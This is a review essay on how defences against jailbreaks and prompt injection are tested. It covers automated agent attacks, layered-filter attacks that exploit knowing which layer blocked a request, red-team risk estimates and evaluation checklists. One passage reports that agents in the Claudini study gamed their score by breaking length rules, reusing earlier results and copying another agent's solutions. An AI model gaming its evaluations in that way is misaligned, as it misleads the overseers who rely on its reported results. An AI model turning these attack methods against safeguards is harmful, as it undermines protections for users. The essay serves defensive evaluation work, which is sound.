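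Researchers often tested a new defence by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier one, without asking what the new defence required. What they lacked was not mainly technical skill, since the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers about attacks contribute to the problem, because they usually present only the final, successful attack and not how it was found. They therefore described their own hypotheses and experiments in the order they made them.

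### Is the problem itself too vague?

A more fundamental explanation is that nobody can test a defence properly without knowing what counts as breaking it. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr develop this into an argument about the whole field of attacks on machine-learning models in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first released in 2025). They make three claims about the move from image classifiers to language models.

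They argue, first, that the problems have become harder to define. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of one piece of training data, and it succeeded if the resulting model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen that data. Developers now want a language model to forget how to make biological weapons but still know biology, and no test marks the exact boundary between the two. Jailbreaks are also hard to define. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text may get harmful output, but this hardly counts as finding a new weakness.

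The problems are also harder for both attackers and defenders. Gradient search works poorly on text, and nobody can write harmfulness as a formula for it to optimise. Rando and colleagues observe that the best jailbreaks often come from people instead. Developers therefore lack the automatic source of strong attacks that they had for images, so they train against known attacks. The automated searches of Nasr and colleagues somewhat weaken the claim that developers lack such a source, though people still beat those searches in the contest.

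The third claim is that results have become harder to evaluate. If a defence's output filter works much like the judge, both will miss the same harmful replies, and the defence can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also update their models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

The paper supports these claims with case studies but doesn't measure how much each difficulty contributes to weak tests. Vague definitions of harm are unlikely to be the main cause, because defences against prompt injection have had equally weak tests. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection often has a clear goal, such as sending an email, and that researchers can check directly whether the attack achieved it. Their title is also stronger than their text, in which they mostly argue that progress has become "increasingly difficult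 to track".

No separate published rebuttal seems to exist, but the paper discusses four opposing views. One is that the field looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because some answers are unacceptable in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third is that layers of imperfect protection may be enough. They accept that layers protect users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

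The fourth view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues respond that models have become better at resisting typical attacks but have improved little in the worst case. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, illustrate the difference. Adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

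There is some evidence of progress against worst-case attacks when the problem is narrow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This evidence would be weaker if the study detected leaks in the same way as the filter, because both could then miss an encoded secret. Still, the result fits Rando and colleagues' advice that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrow, well-defined problems where they can measure progress.

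### When a weaker test is enough

Defenders can reply that they only meant to stop people who copy prompts they find online, not determined attackers. They can also argue that a full adaptive test of every new idea would waste effort. A static test can reject a bad idea with a few hundred queries, and if known prompts already beat a defence, nobody needs to run 51 million more queries to attack it.

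Both replies work if the paper claims no more than it tested. For example, it could claim that a defence cuts the success rate of a named set of jailbreaks from 60% to 3% on two named models. That result wouldn't justify calling the defence robust or claiming, as the circuit-breakers paper did, that it works against attacks nobody has tried. Rando and colleagues similarly want each paper to state whether it aims to address a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it by that aim.

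A claim about casual attackers can also go out of date. Once an expert publishes an attack that beats the defence, people with no expertise can copy it. Such a claim suits jailbreaks better than prompt injections, because someone using prompt injection to steal data or money has more reason to study the defence.

The argument about wasted effort applies to a full adaptive test but not to a small one. The attack in *TriShieldRAG* needed only knowledge of the design, which developers already have. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand. A few hours of this may show them that their claim is wrong, and if the attempt fails, they can report what they tried.

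## Can AI agents carry out the adaptive attacks?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one has to be tuned to its defence. They presumably had fixed procedures in mind, such as a standard set of gradient attacks that anyone can run unchanged. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, is more flexible. It can read a defence's source code, try an attack, look at what went wrong and try again, roughly as people do. If agents did this well, lack of time or skill would no longer be much of a reason to publish an untested defence.

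Two studies each test part of this task. Agents tried to break published defences in one study and to improve published attacks in the other.

### Breaking published defences

Carlini and Tramèr, who both signed the 2020 claim, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of defences for image classifiers. An agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. It succeeds if its altered images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half the normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences in the code their researchers released and 24 more rewritten as short, clean homework exercises.

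Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%). The study's first version gave its success rate on the real research code as 17% by one count and 13% by another, and the published version gives only the 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the real code, breaking 11 of 51 defences (the 21% that other work sometimes cites), but worse on the exercises, breaking 13 of 24.

The agents worked through four steps, so it is possible to see where they got stuck. These are the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the real code:

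| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Compute gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Take one gradient step that helps the attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a full attack that succeeds | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the attack began. The defence is often hard to find among a thousand unrelated lines of research code, and many defences alter the image in ways that are hard to convert into the form an attack needs. Older code was even harder to work with. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

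The other half of the failures had less to do with untidy code. Where the agent could run a defence but not get gradients, the cause was nearly always a step with no obvious smooth substitute, which is the problem that BPDA addresses. In one case the agent wrote its own gradient for such a step, but it was just the sum of the image's pixels. When a defence masked its gradients and the full attack stalled, the agent never found the right fix. Solving these problems is what makes an attack adaptive, and the agents of early 2025 were bad at it. Comparing the 51 real defences with the 24 exercises also somewhat overstates the effect of messy code, since the exercises aren't tidy copies of those defences and may have been easier to break anyway.

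However, a perfect score on the real code may be impossible, because the list includes several forms of adversarial training. This was the one approach that held up when Athalye and colleagues re-tested image defences, and even an expert might not be able to halve the accuracy of a classifier trained this way.

Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Agents succeeded only after the researchers had divided the work into the four steps above, which suit gradient attacks on images and would not carry over directly to jailbreaks. But an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so even a low success rate would justify running one before publication.

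The published version of *AutoAdvExBench* adds newer results, in which Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. The 37% is probably out of date, because nobody seems to have published a run with a 2026 model. In March 2026 the public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, included no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the failures were programming failures, so models that program better should do much better, though there is less reason to expect this where the obstacle is masked gradients.

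### Improving the attacks themselves

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, March 2026, since revised) gave its agents working code for 33 published attack methods, including GCG, along with the methods' scores, and asked them to write better attacks. The agents therefore didn't have to deal with messy code.

The agent, which is Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the experiments, writes programs that search for jailbreaks rather than writing the jailbreaks itself. In each round, it reads the earlier methods and results, designs a new search method, writes the code, runs it on a graphics processor and uses the outcome to plan the next attempt. Each method's score is GCG's loss for a chosen reply. Every method gets the same suffix length and the same amount of computation, so none can score better merely by running for longer. Afterwards, the researchers test the methods on targets the agent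 never saw.

In the first experiment, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that reads a developer's written policy and decides whether a message breaks it. An attack succeeds if the filter labels a harmful request safe. On held-out requests, the best method written by an agent succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. These rates cover only the filter, and an attacker would still need a request that also works on the model behind it.

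The second experiment was a harder test of whether the methods generalise. The agents developed them on small, unrelated models, using random strings of tokens as the target replies. The researchers then used the methods to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist prompt injection, on 50 ordinary tasks. An attack succeeded if it made the model print one fixed word instead of doing the task. The best agent-written methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The search methods transferred to the new model, but each suffix still had to be optimised against Meta-SecAlign itself, with full access to its weights.

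The tuned methods were a serious comparison because a standard tuning program had made 100 trials with each of 25 earlier methods, while each agent had 100 experiments in all. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, also reached 100%, and GPT-5.5 reached 92%, so the result didn't depend on Claude. A fourth agent, GLM-5.1, beat the untuned methods on random targets but not the best tuned one.

The size of the lead is less certain. In the March version, the agent's best method succeeded 40% of the time against the filter, and no earlier method exceeded 10%. The best earlier method against Meta-SecAlign-70B succeeded 56% of the time. In the revision, the agent's lead against the filter shrank from at least fourfold to less than twofold because the earlier methods did much better. The size of an agent's lead depends a good deal on how much effort went into the methods it is compared with.

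Two technical choices also limit how far the figures apply in practice. Panfilov and colleagues ran both large models in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory, and this form might be easier or harder to attack than the original. They also entered the attacks as token numbers rather than text. Some of the Meta-SecAlign suffixes might not turn back into the same tokens when typed as text, so an attacker who can only enter text could have less success.

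### Where the gains came from

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. They did far worse when Panfilov and colleagues gave them only GCG to start from instead of the whole library. The drop may partly reflect less effort, since the study did not fix how much reasoning an agent could do per experiment, and GPT-5.5 used 154 million tokens in this run and 260 million in the full one. But the drop also fits how the agents worked with the full library. They mostly merged two or more published methods and then adjusted the settings, and these adjusted versions make up most of what they wrote. Claude and Kimi, working separately, combined the same two published methods, with only a few settings different. Most of the new ideas were ways to get the search moving again when it got stuck.

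Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm in these results. They regard the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and suggest that their set-up may have limited novelty, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person would try out fragments. That is possible but untested. A lack of novelty may not matter much for defence testing, since the attacks that broke the thirteen image defences in 2020 also used only known techniques. But the people who designed those attacks had to work out which technique suited a particular defence, and neither the tuning nor the merging in *Claudini* required the agents to do that.

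The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run against the filter, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the score. It used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and began each search from the best suffix of the last one. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the methods were no better on held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found a loophole within eight attempts. In the run with only GCG, it also found Claude's solutions on the shared machines and tried to build on them, so the researchers restarted that run from an earlier point. Anyone who uses an agent to test a defence should therefore check the agent's successes by running them on fresh requests through the complete defended system.

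### Automated search as a minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues propose that any new defence should have to withstand at least a search like theirs, and that a claim of robustness is not credible if the defence fails. Most research groups could afford such a search. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, with five graphics processors per run. GPT-5.5's experiments averaged 19 minutes each, so 100 of them took about 32 hours. Testing the finished methods on a large model costs extra.

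The proposal makes sense as a way to reject claims. If the search breaks a defence under the conditions its developers stated, their claim is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote the attack. A defence that only claims to stop attackers without access to the weights would need a different search, which the proposal doesn't cover. The proposal also sets no threshold for the attack success rate that counts as failure. Surviving the search would prove little about a defence, partly because people still beat an automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

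It would prove little partly because the agent lowers a loss that somebody else has chosen. Tramèr and colleagues warned that even a perfect optimiser can fail with a badly chosen loss. For example, GCG did far better against circuit breakers once Geisler and colleagues had it aim at harmful replies. *Claudini* includes that improved attack among its 33 methods, but without the judge that made it effective, so that all methods could compete on the same loss. In this form it came third from last on random targets, while ordinary GCG came eighth. Panfilov and colleagues themselves say that a low rank there does not make a method weak. A search that started from this ranking would discard an attack that suits circuit breakers much better than ordinary GCG does.

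Agents can also improve attacks without using a loss. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites whole attack programs, and a panel of models judges the results. The agent produced better attacks when it could rewrite the program than when it could only choose from a library of strategies, and it did worst when it could only adjust settings. However, the comparison used only one target model, GPT-4.1. The study tested models without added defences, but the same approach could be applied to a defended system by using the system's actual replies to score each attack.

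A search can also miss the defence. In both *Claudini* experiments the defence was the model under attack, either a filter that is itself a language model or a model trained to resist attacks, so a loss computed on that model covered the whole defence. This would not be true of a smoothing defence, a separate detector or a set of rules about tool calls. For example, the suffixes that beat OpenAI's filter are largely unreadable, and a simple perplexity filter would probably catch most of them. The developer of a perplexity filter could run the search unchanged, see it fail and report that the filter had withstood an adaptive attack. To avoid this, somebody has to include the defence in the score that the search optimises, and authors' own adaptive attacks have often gone wrong at this step. An agent could perhaps do it by reading the defence's code, as the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* did, but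 their record with real code and masked gradients, which is the best evidence available, isn't encouraging.

If passing became a condition of publication, developers would also adjust their defences until they passed. Masking the gradients might be enough to pass, because the strongest methods in *Claudini* all use gradients and the methods that don't came near the bottom. Two agents converged on the same algorithm, so a defence could also be fitted to that algorithm and stay vulnerable to others. The test would be harder to game if it required a variety of attacks, and *AutoPI* (2026), which automates prompt injection attacks, argues that red-teaming should look for substantially different attacks as well as a high success rate.

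A defence can also appear to resist attacks because it stops the system from doing most of its ordinary work. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark in the AutoDojo study, the automated attack had little effect against Progent. But with Progent running, both models completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks even when nobody attacked them, compared with 37% and 47% with no defence.

Some developers are already suitably cautious when a search for attacks fails. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence that checks what agents do at the point of action, tested AutoDojo with one model and found that it hardly improved on the original attacks. The paper left AutoDojo out of its adaptive tests, on the grounds that it put little extra pressure on the defence, and said that the setting needs stronger attack strategies. If a fixed rule had made AutoDojo the minimum test, the same result would have counted as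 a pass.

The tools could also help attackers. Panfilov and colleagues released all their methods and see little potential for serious misuse, because the attacks need the target's weights and are not much stronger than earlier ones. This argument is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, since further training removes its refusals more easily. It is less convincing for an open filter that a company places in front of a closed model. An attacker can download the same filter, optimise suffixes against it in private and send them to the company's product, provided they still work when typed as text. *AutoRISE* also found strategies that carried over to five families of models with modest resources, so keeping weights secret would not stop every automated attack. Withholding the tools would do little to help, because the agents and most of the 33 methods they started from are already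 public. Developers can at least use the same search to look for attacks first.

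## How are the safeguards of deployed systems red-teamed?

Unlike a published defence, a company that runs a model as a product can respond to attacks by closing accounts, looking for suspicious patterns across conversations and repairing weaknesses soon after somebody reports them. It also faces far more attackers than any study could recruit, so some will probably succeed. Testers of deployed systems therefore ask not only whether anyone can break the safeguards, but also how much effort a break takes, how widely it works, and how soon the developer finds and repairs it.

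Red-teamers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, and a single jailbreak that works on all of them saves a lot of time and is easy to share.

### AISI's five steps

In February 2025 AISI recommended that developers evaluate their safeguards against misuse in five steps:

1. State the requirement. If a usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
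2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence, such as red-teaming of single safeguards or of the whole set, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
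4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI suggests showing this justification to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version of it, with parts removed if necessary.

The list includes static tests as well as red-teaming, so a developer could follow all five steps and still rely on the kind of evidence that made many published defences look strong. The steps also don't specify how effective a safeguard has to be. AISI addressed this in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives a worked example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

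### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps someone would take to cause a particular harm. Red-team members, who earn large sums for succeeding, then try to get the assistant to fulfil these requests. An answer counts in full only if it is as useful as the one the model would give without safeguards. For each member, the developer plots the number of fulfilled requests against the hours spent.

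A red team that keeps losing its accounts gets little done, so the system notifies testers when it would have banned them, but leaves their accounts open. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the first team's hours.

The next step turns hours into risk. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of causing the harm after *t* days of trying, then

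*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*),

where "pre" stands for the assistant without safeguards and "post" for the assistant with them. In words, the safeguards don't change how far a novice can get, only how long it takes. The developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time that people are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed equation for that world uses the success rates of the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, since no safeguarded assistant could then appear to add any risk.)

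In an invented example, ten novices a year attempt such an attack. The red team finds that attackers spend a day evading the safeguards for each day of useful help, so someone with 60 days gets only as far as they would in 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Experts supply the other numbers, including a 0.2% chance of success after 15 days with the unprotected assistant.

| Time the novice will spend | Novices per year | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
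|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 3 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 1 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.082 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.041 successful attacks per year (0.082 − 0.041), while the unprotected one would add 0.239. If the developer's limit is 0.05, the safeguards pass. But this result depends as much on the experts' guesses as on the red team's work. With 13 attempts a year instead of 10, in the same proportions, the added risk would be 0.053 and the safeguards would fail.

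A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy would remove the extra days needed to evade the safeguards, and the added risk would climb towards 0.239, nearly five times the limit. The rise would be gradual because novices need weeks or months to use what they learn. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The developer in their example keeps red-teaming after release and promises to respond to rising risk within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and describe the whole calculation, including the three months, as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

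The argument works best for harms that take a long time and many requests. If a user could do great damage within days, or with a few answers, a repair after a month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases open. The argument also assumes that the red team is more capable than the novices it represents. That is probably true of individuals, but novices can also use jailbreaks that experts have posted online, so the red team in the example is allowed to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market.

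### Testing layers separately and together

Commercial systems often use one filter on a model's inputs and another on its outputs. Outside researchers can't take these systems apart, so a group from AISI and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, built a similar one from open models. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2025) describes how they attacked it.

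The researchers set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defender and which they consider too many for most products. They first ran three general-purpose attacks that were not designed to evade the filters. The main test set was ClearHarm, a collection of requests with no innocent use. With the best pair of filters, the attack success rate was 0%, even though the strongest attack was allowed 40 attempts at each request.

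The researchers then attacked the layers in stages, developing a way past each one and combining these methods. They had black-box access but could see which layer had blocked a prompt. The best of the four combinations they tried succeeded on 71% of the requests, again with 40 attempts each. The search took 507 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

Layered defences are much easier to break when the attacker can see which layer blocked a request. Suppose that each of two filters has a weakness that takes 1,000 attempts to find. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request can find the weaknesses one at a time, in about 2,000 attempts, while one who can't has to find both at once, which could take a million. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make all refusals look alike and to hide differences in response time. At the time of their study, Claude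 Opus 4 told users which component had blocked a request, and users could work it out for GPT-5. They report that attacking one component at a time also exposed vulnerabilities in both products.

Hiding this information would not stop every attack. The researchers also used a stand-in system with different filters to develop a staged attack, then tried it on the original system. It succeeded on 33% of the requests and took only 15 hours of computing. They call this evidence that an attacker needs no access to the target while preparing the attack. But to save time, they picked their best candidates by checking them against the target's individual filters, which a real attacker might be unable to do. They also expect this version to fail against filters that check a reply while the model is still writing it. OpenAI has since added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that can interrupt an answer while it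 is being written.

A developer who tested the complete system only with the general-purpose attacks would have reported a perfect score. Testing each layer separately would have revealed the weaknesses, but it could also mislead, because the parts of a combined attack interfere with each other. On the model with no filters, the staged attack did worse than the simple attack it was built on, because the additions distracted the model from the request. A tester therefore has to attack each layer separately, then attack the whole system to see whether a prompt that passes every layer still gets a useful answer. The filters provided some protection, since even the best staged attack succeeded less often than the simple attack did on the undefended model.

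### How long experts need

AISI measures the strength of commercial safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives three comparisons where both times are known.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two systems six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Kind of request (same model) | 10 minutes for other misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
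| Access to the weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

The first row is the source of the often-repeated claim that jailbreaking became 40 times harder in six months. The older system was broken using a weakness that was already public, while the newer one required a new attack. But two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas can't establish a trend across the industry. The second row shows a gap almost as large within a single model. AISI also found that more capable models were hardly more robust. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public contest. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

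AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and it kept finding them in 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours. The 2026 figures are for cyberattacks and the seven-hour figure is for biology, so they don't show whether jailbreaks are still taking longer to find.

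Expert hours are also a rough measure of attack effort. They leave out money, the number of queries and the risk of a ban, and a different expert might take half or twice as long. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff. Automation could make the measure obsolete. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

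FAR.AI measures cost in dollars instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-designed attacks, and ran them on four leading models in July 2026. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

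| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The last two costs, from the announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower limits. If a thousand random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model did no better or did worse.

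GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score in this test, although AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every round before its launch. OpenAI had since fixed the ones AISI reported, which may explain some of the difference. The attacks also differed, as Timm and colleagues deliberately left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target. They present their standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee security. Their results are good evidence that two of the four models had weak safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the other two were hard for a determined attacker to break.

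### What different testers can see

A developer's own red team can read the model's weights and the filters' scores, study real attacks in the product's logs, and run searches that few outsiders could afford. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 460 times the computing used in the staged-attack study, even if each of that study's newer processors is counted as three A100s. Outsiders still found jailbreaks that the company had to repair, so a large internal search doesn't make outside testing redundant. An internal team may also be reluctant to delay a launch. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as British prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers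 lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express.

Invited testers such as AISI see more than a customer but less than the developer. They can often test a model before its release, and OpenAI has switched off classifiers for them, as it did for the Astra test. They report their findings privately, so the developer can fix a weakness before others learn of it. Some of this work continues between launches. OpenAI describes AISI's red-teaming of its biological safeguards, which covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as a continuing collaboration. In 2026 AISI also attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally, which customers cannot reach. But invited testers depend on the company's cooperation, and they may not get to check the final fix, as the GPT-5.5 test showed.

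Developers pay bounty hunters for each jailbreak they report. The hunters generally work with the product as customers see it, so they may not know which filter stopped them or why. Their strengths are that there are many of them and that they can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Clymer and colleagues suggest using a bounty programme as a running measure of how hard the safeguards are to break. In their example, the developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. A programme that receives few reports is hard to interpret, because hunters may have found nothing, or they may think the reward too small, and a criminal buyer might offer more.

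Outsiders rarely get white-box access to a closed system, probably in part because the company could not undo a leak. AISI's principles accept that developers may withhold some details of their filters for commercial reasons, and McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to control access to their filters tightly. A company can also argue that a black-box test is more realistic.

This caution is reasonable, but it limits what an outside test can establish. If AISI's experts fail to break a product in 20 hours, people with similar skills and access will probably find it difficult too, but a white-box search might still find a weakness in an afternoon. A company could make outside tests more informative without sharing any weights, by showing trusted testers the filters' scores and letting them attack each layer separately.

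### Official requirements and developers' reports

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and document it. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds that safeguards should be robust to adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Neither sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of expert hours that a safeguard must withstand. AISI's five steps are recommendations, so in practice developers decide how hard their safeguards should be to break.

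Developers' reports describe the testing effort more fully than the resulting level of protection. OpenAI writes that for GPT-5.6 it used human experts, outside testers and automated search, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the weakness and tests again. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but concedes that they hinder some harmless users. The increase in blocking may make no difference to an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak.

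Retesting only reported jailbreaks can also miss problems, because a repair may stop one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. According to Penligent, AISI expected more red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to find methods similar to those OpenAI had just dealt with. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and also ran new automated attacks, which better test whether the repairs generalise.

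Developers have to repeat this work for every new model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's disclosure that the two successor models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz reads as only a partial fix.

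## What must an evaluation contain to support a defence claim?

Companies and researchers ask others to trust a defence based on a test. The most detailed advice on what such a test needs comes from image research. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and each item would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. They warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

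Most of the checklist also applies to language models. The main addition is a check on the judge that decides whether a reply is harmful. Evaluating an image classifier doesn't require a judge because its labels are either right or wrong.

### The claim and its controls

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker who may rewrite the model's weights can defeat any defence. The threat model also protects the defenders, because critics have to stay within it. If the defenders claim only to stop text prompts, researchers may learn something useful from an attack on the model's embeddings, but that attack doesn't refute the claim.

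The attacker should know how the defence works, apart from small secrets that the defender can easily replace. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker must not be able to extract such a secret by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails this test, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing expected and observed outputs.

The attacker's goal also has to be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A defence tested on such requests can get credit for refusing questions that a model should answer.

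The undefended control must face the same attack, with the same number of attempts, as the defended model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and another, GCG, succeeded 31% of the time. But the first attack's result used the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG's used only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies.

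A defended model often differs from the original in ways unrelated to security. Carlini and colleagues recommend a second control that keeps these other changes and removes only the defence. Suppose a developer adds a filter and also limits replies to 100 words. If attacks fail just as often with the word limit alone, their failure can't be credited to the filter.

### An attack that could have worked

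The attack has to target whatever the defence relies on. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to ask why existing attacks fail and what changes would make them succeed. They also suggest testing a new attack on a system it should break. For a randomised defence, the tester can fix the random choice and attack that single version. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. For a steering defence, the tester could reduce the steering strength towards zero and check that attacks start to succeed.

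The attacker's computing budget matters too. Nasr and colleagues write that building a defence often looks "deceptively easy" when the attacker has little computing power. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of search steps to see whether more attacks succeed, and plotting success against the number of steps. Suppose that attacks on an undefended model succeed on 40% of requests with 10 attempts each and on 70% with 1,000, and that a defence lowers these rates to 1% and 45%. A paper that stopped at 10 attempts could report a fortyfold reduction, but at 1,000 attempts the defence prevents only about a third of the successes. The curve should continue until it flattens. Even a flat curve may only mean that the search is stuck, and the warning signs of masked gradients can help detect this.

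### Ordinary use, released code and outside testers

An evaluation must also measure how much the defence hinders ordinary users. Even a low rate of false alarms can matter when attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and the defence wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, it blocks about 100 harmless messages for every attack. For a detector, Carlini and colleagues want a curve showing how both kinds of error change with the threshold, because results at a single threshold can hide a poor trade-off. For agents, Narisetty and colleagues would also measure how often the defence asks the user for approval and how much it slows the system down.

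Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that testing a defence on harmless requests takes little compute, because each request needs only one reply. They recommend harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. A request for a sample phishing email is less suitable, because developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should write one.

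Released code lets other people check the evaluation. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the image defences from ICLR 2018 as testing them. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the exact model they tested and a simple script that runs the whole defence on one input.

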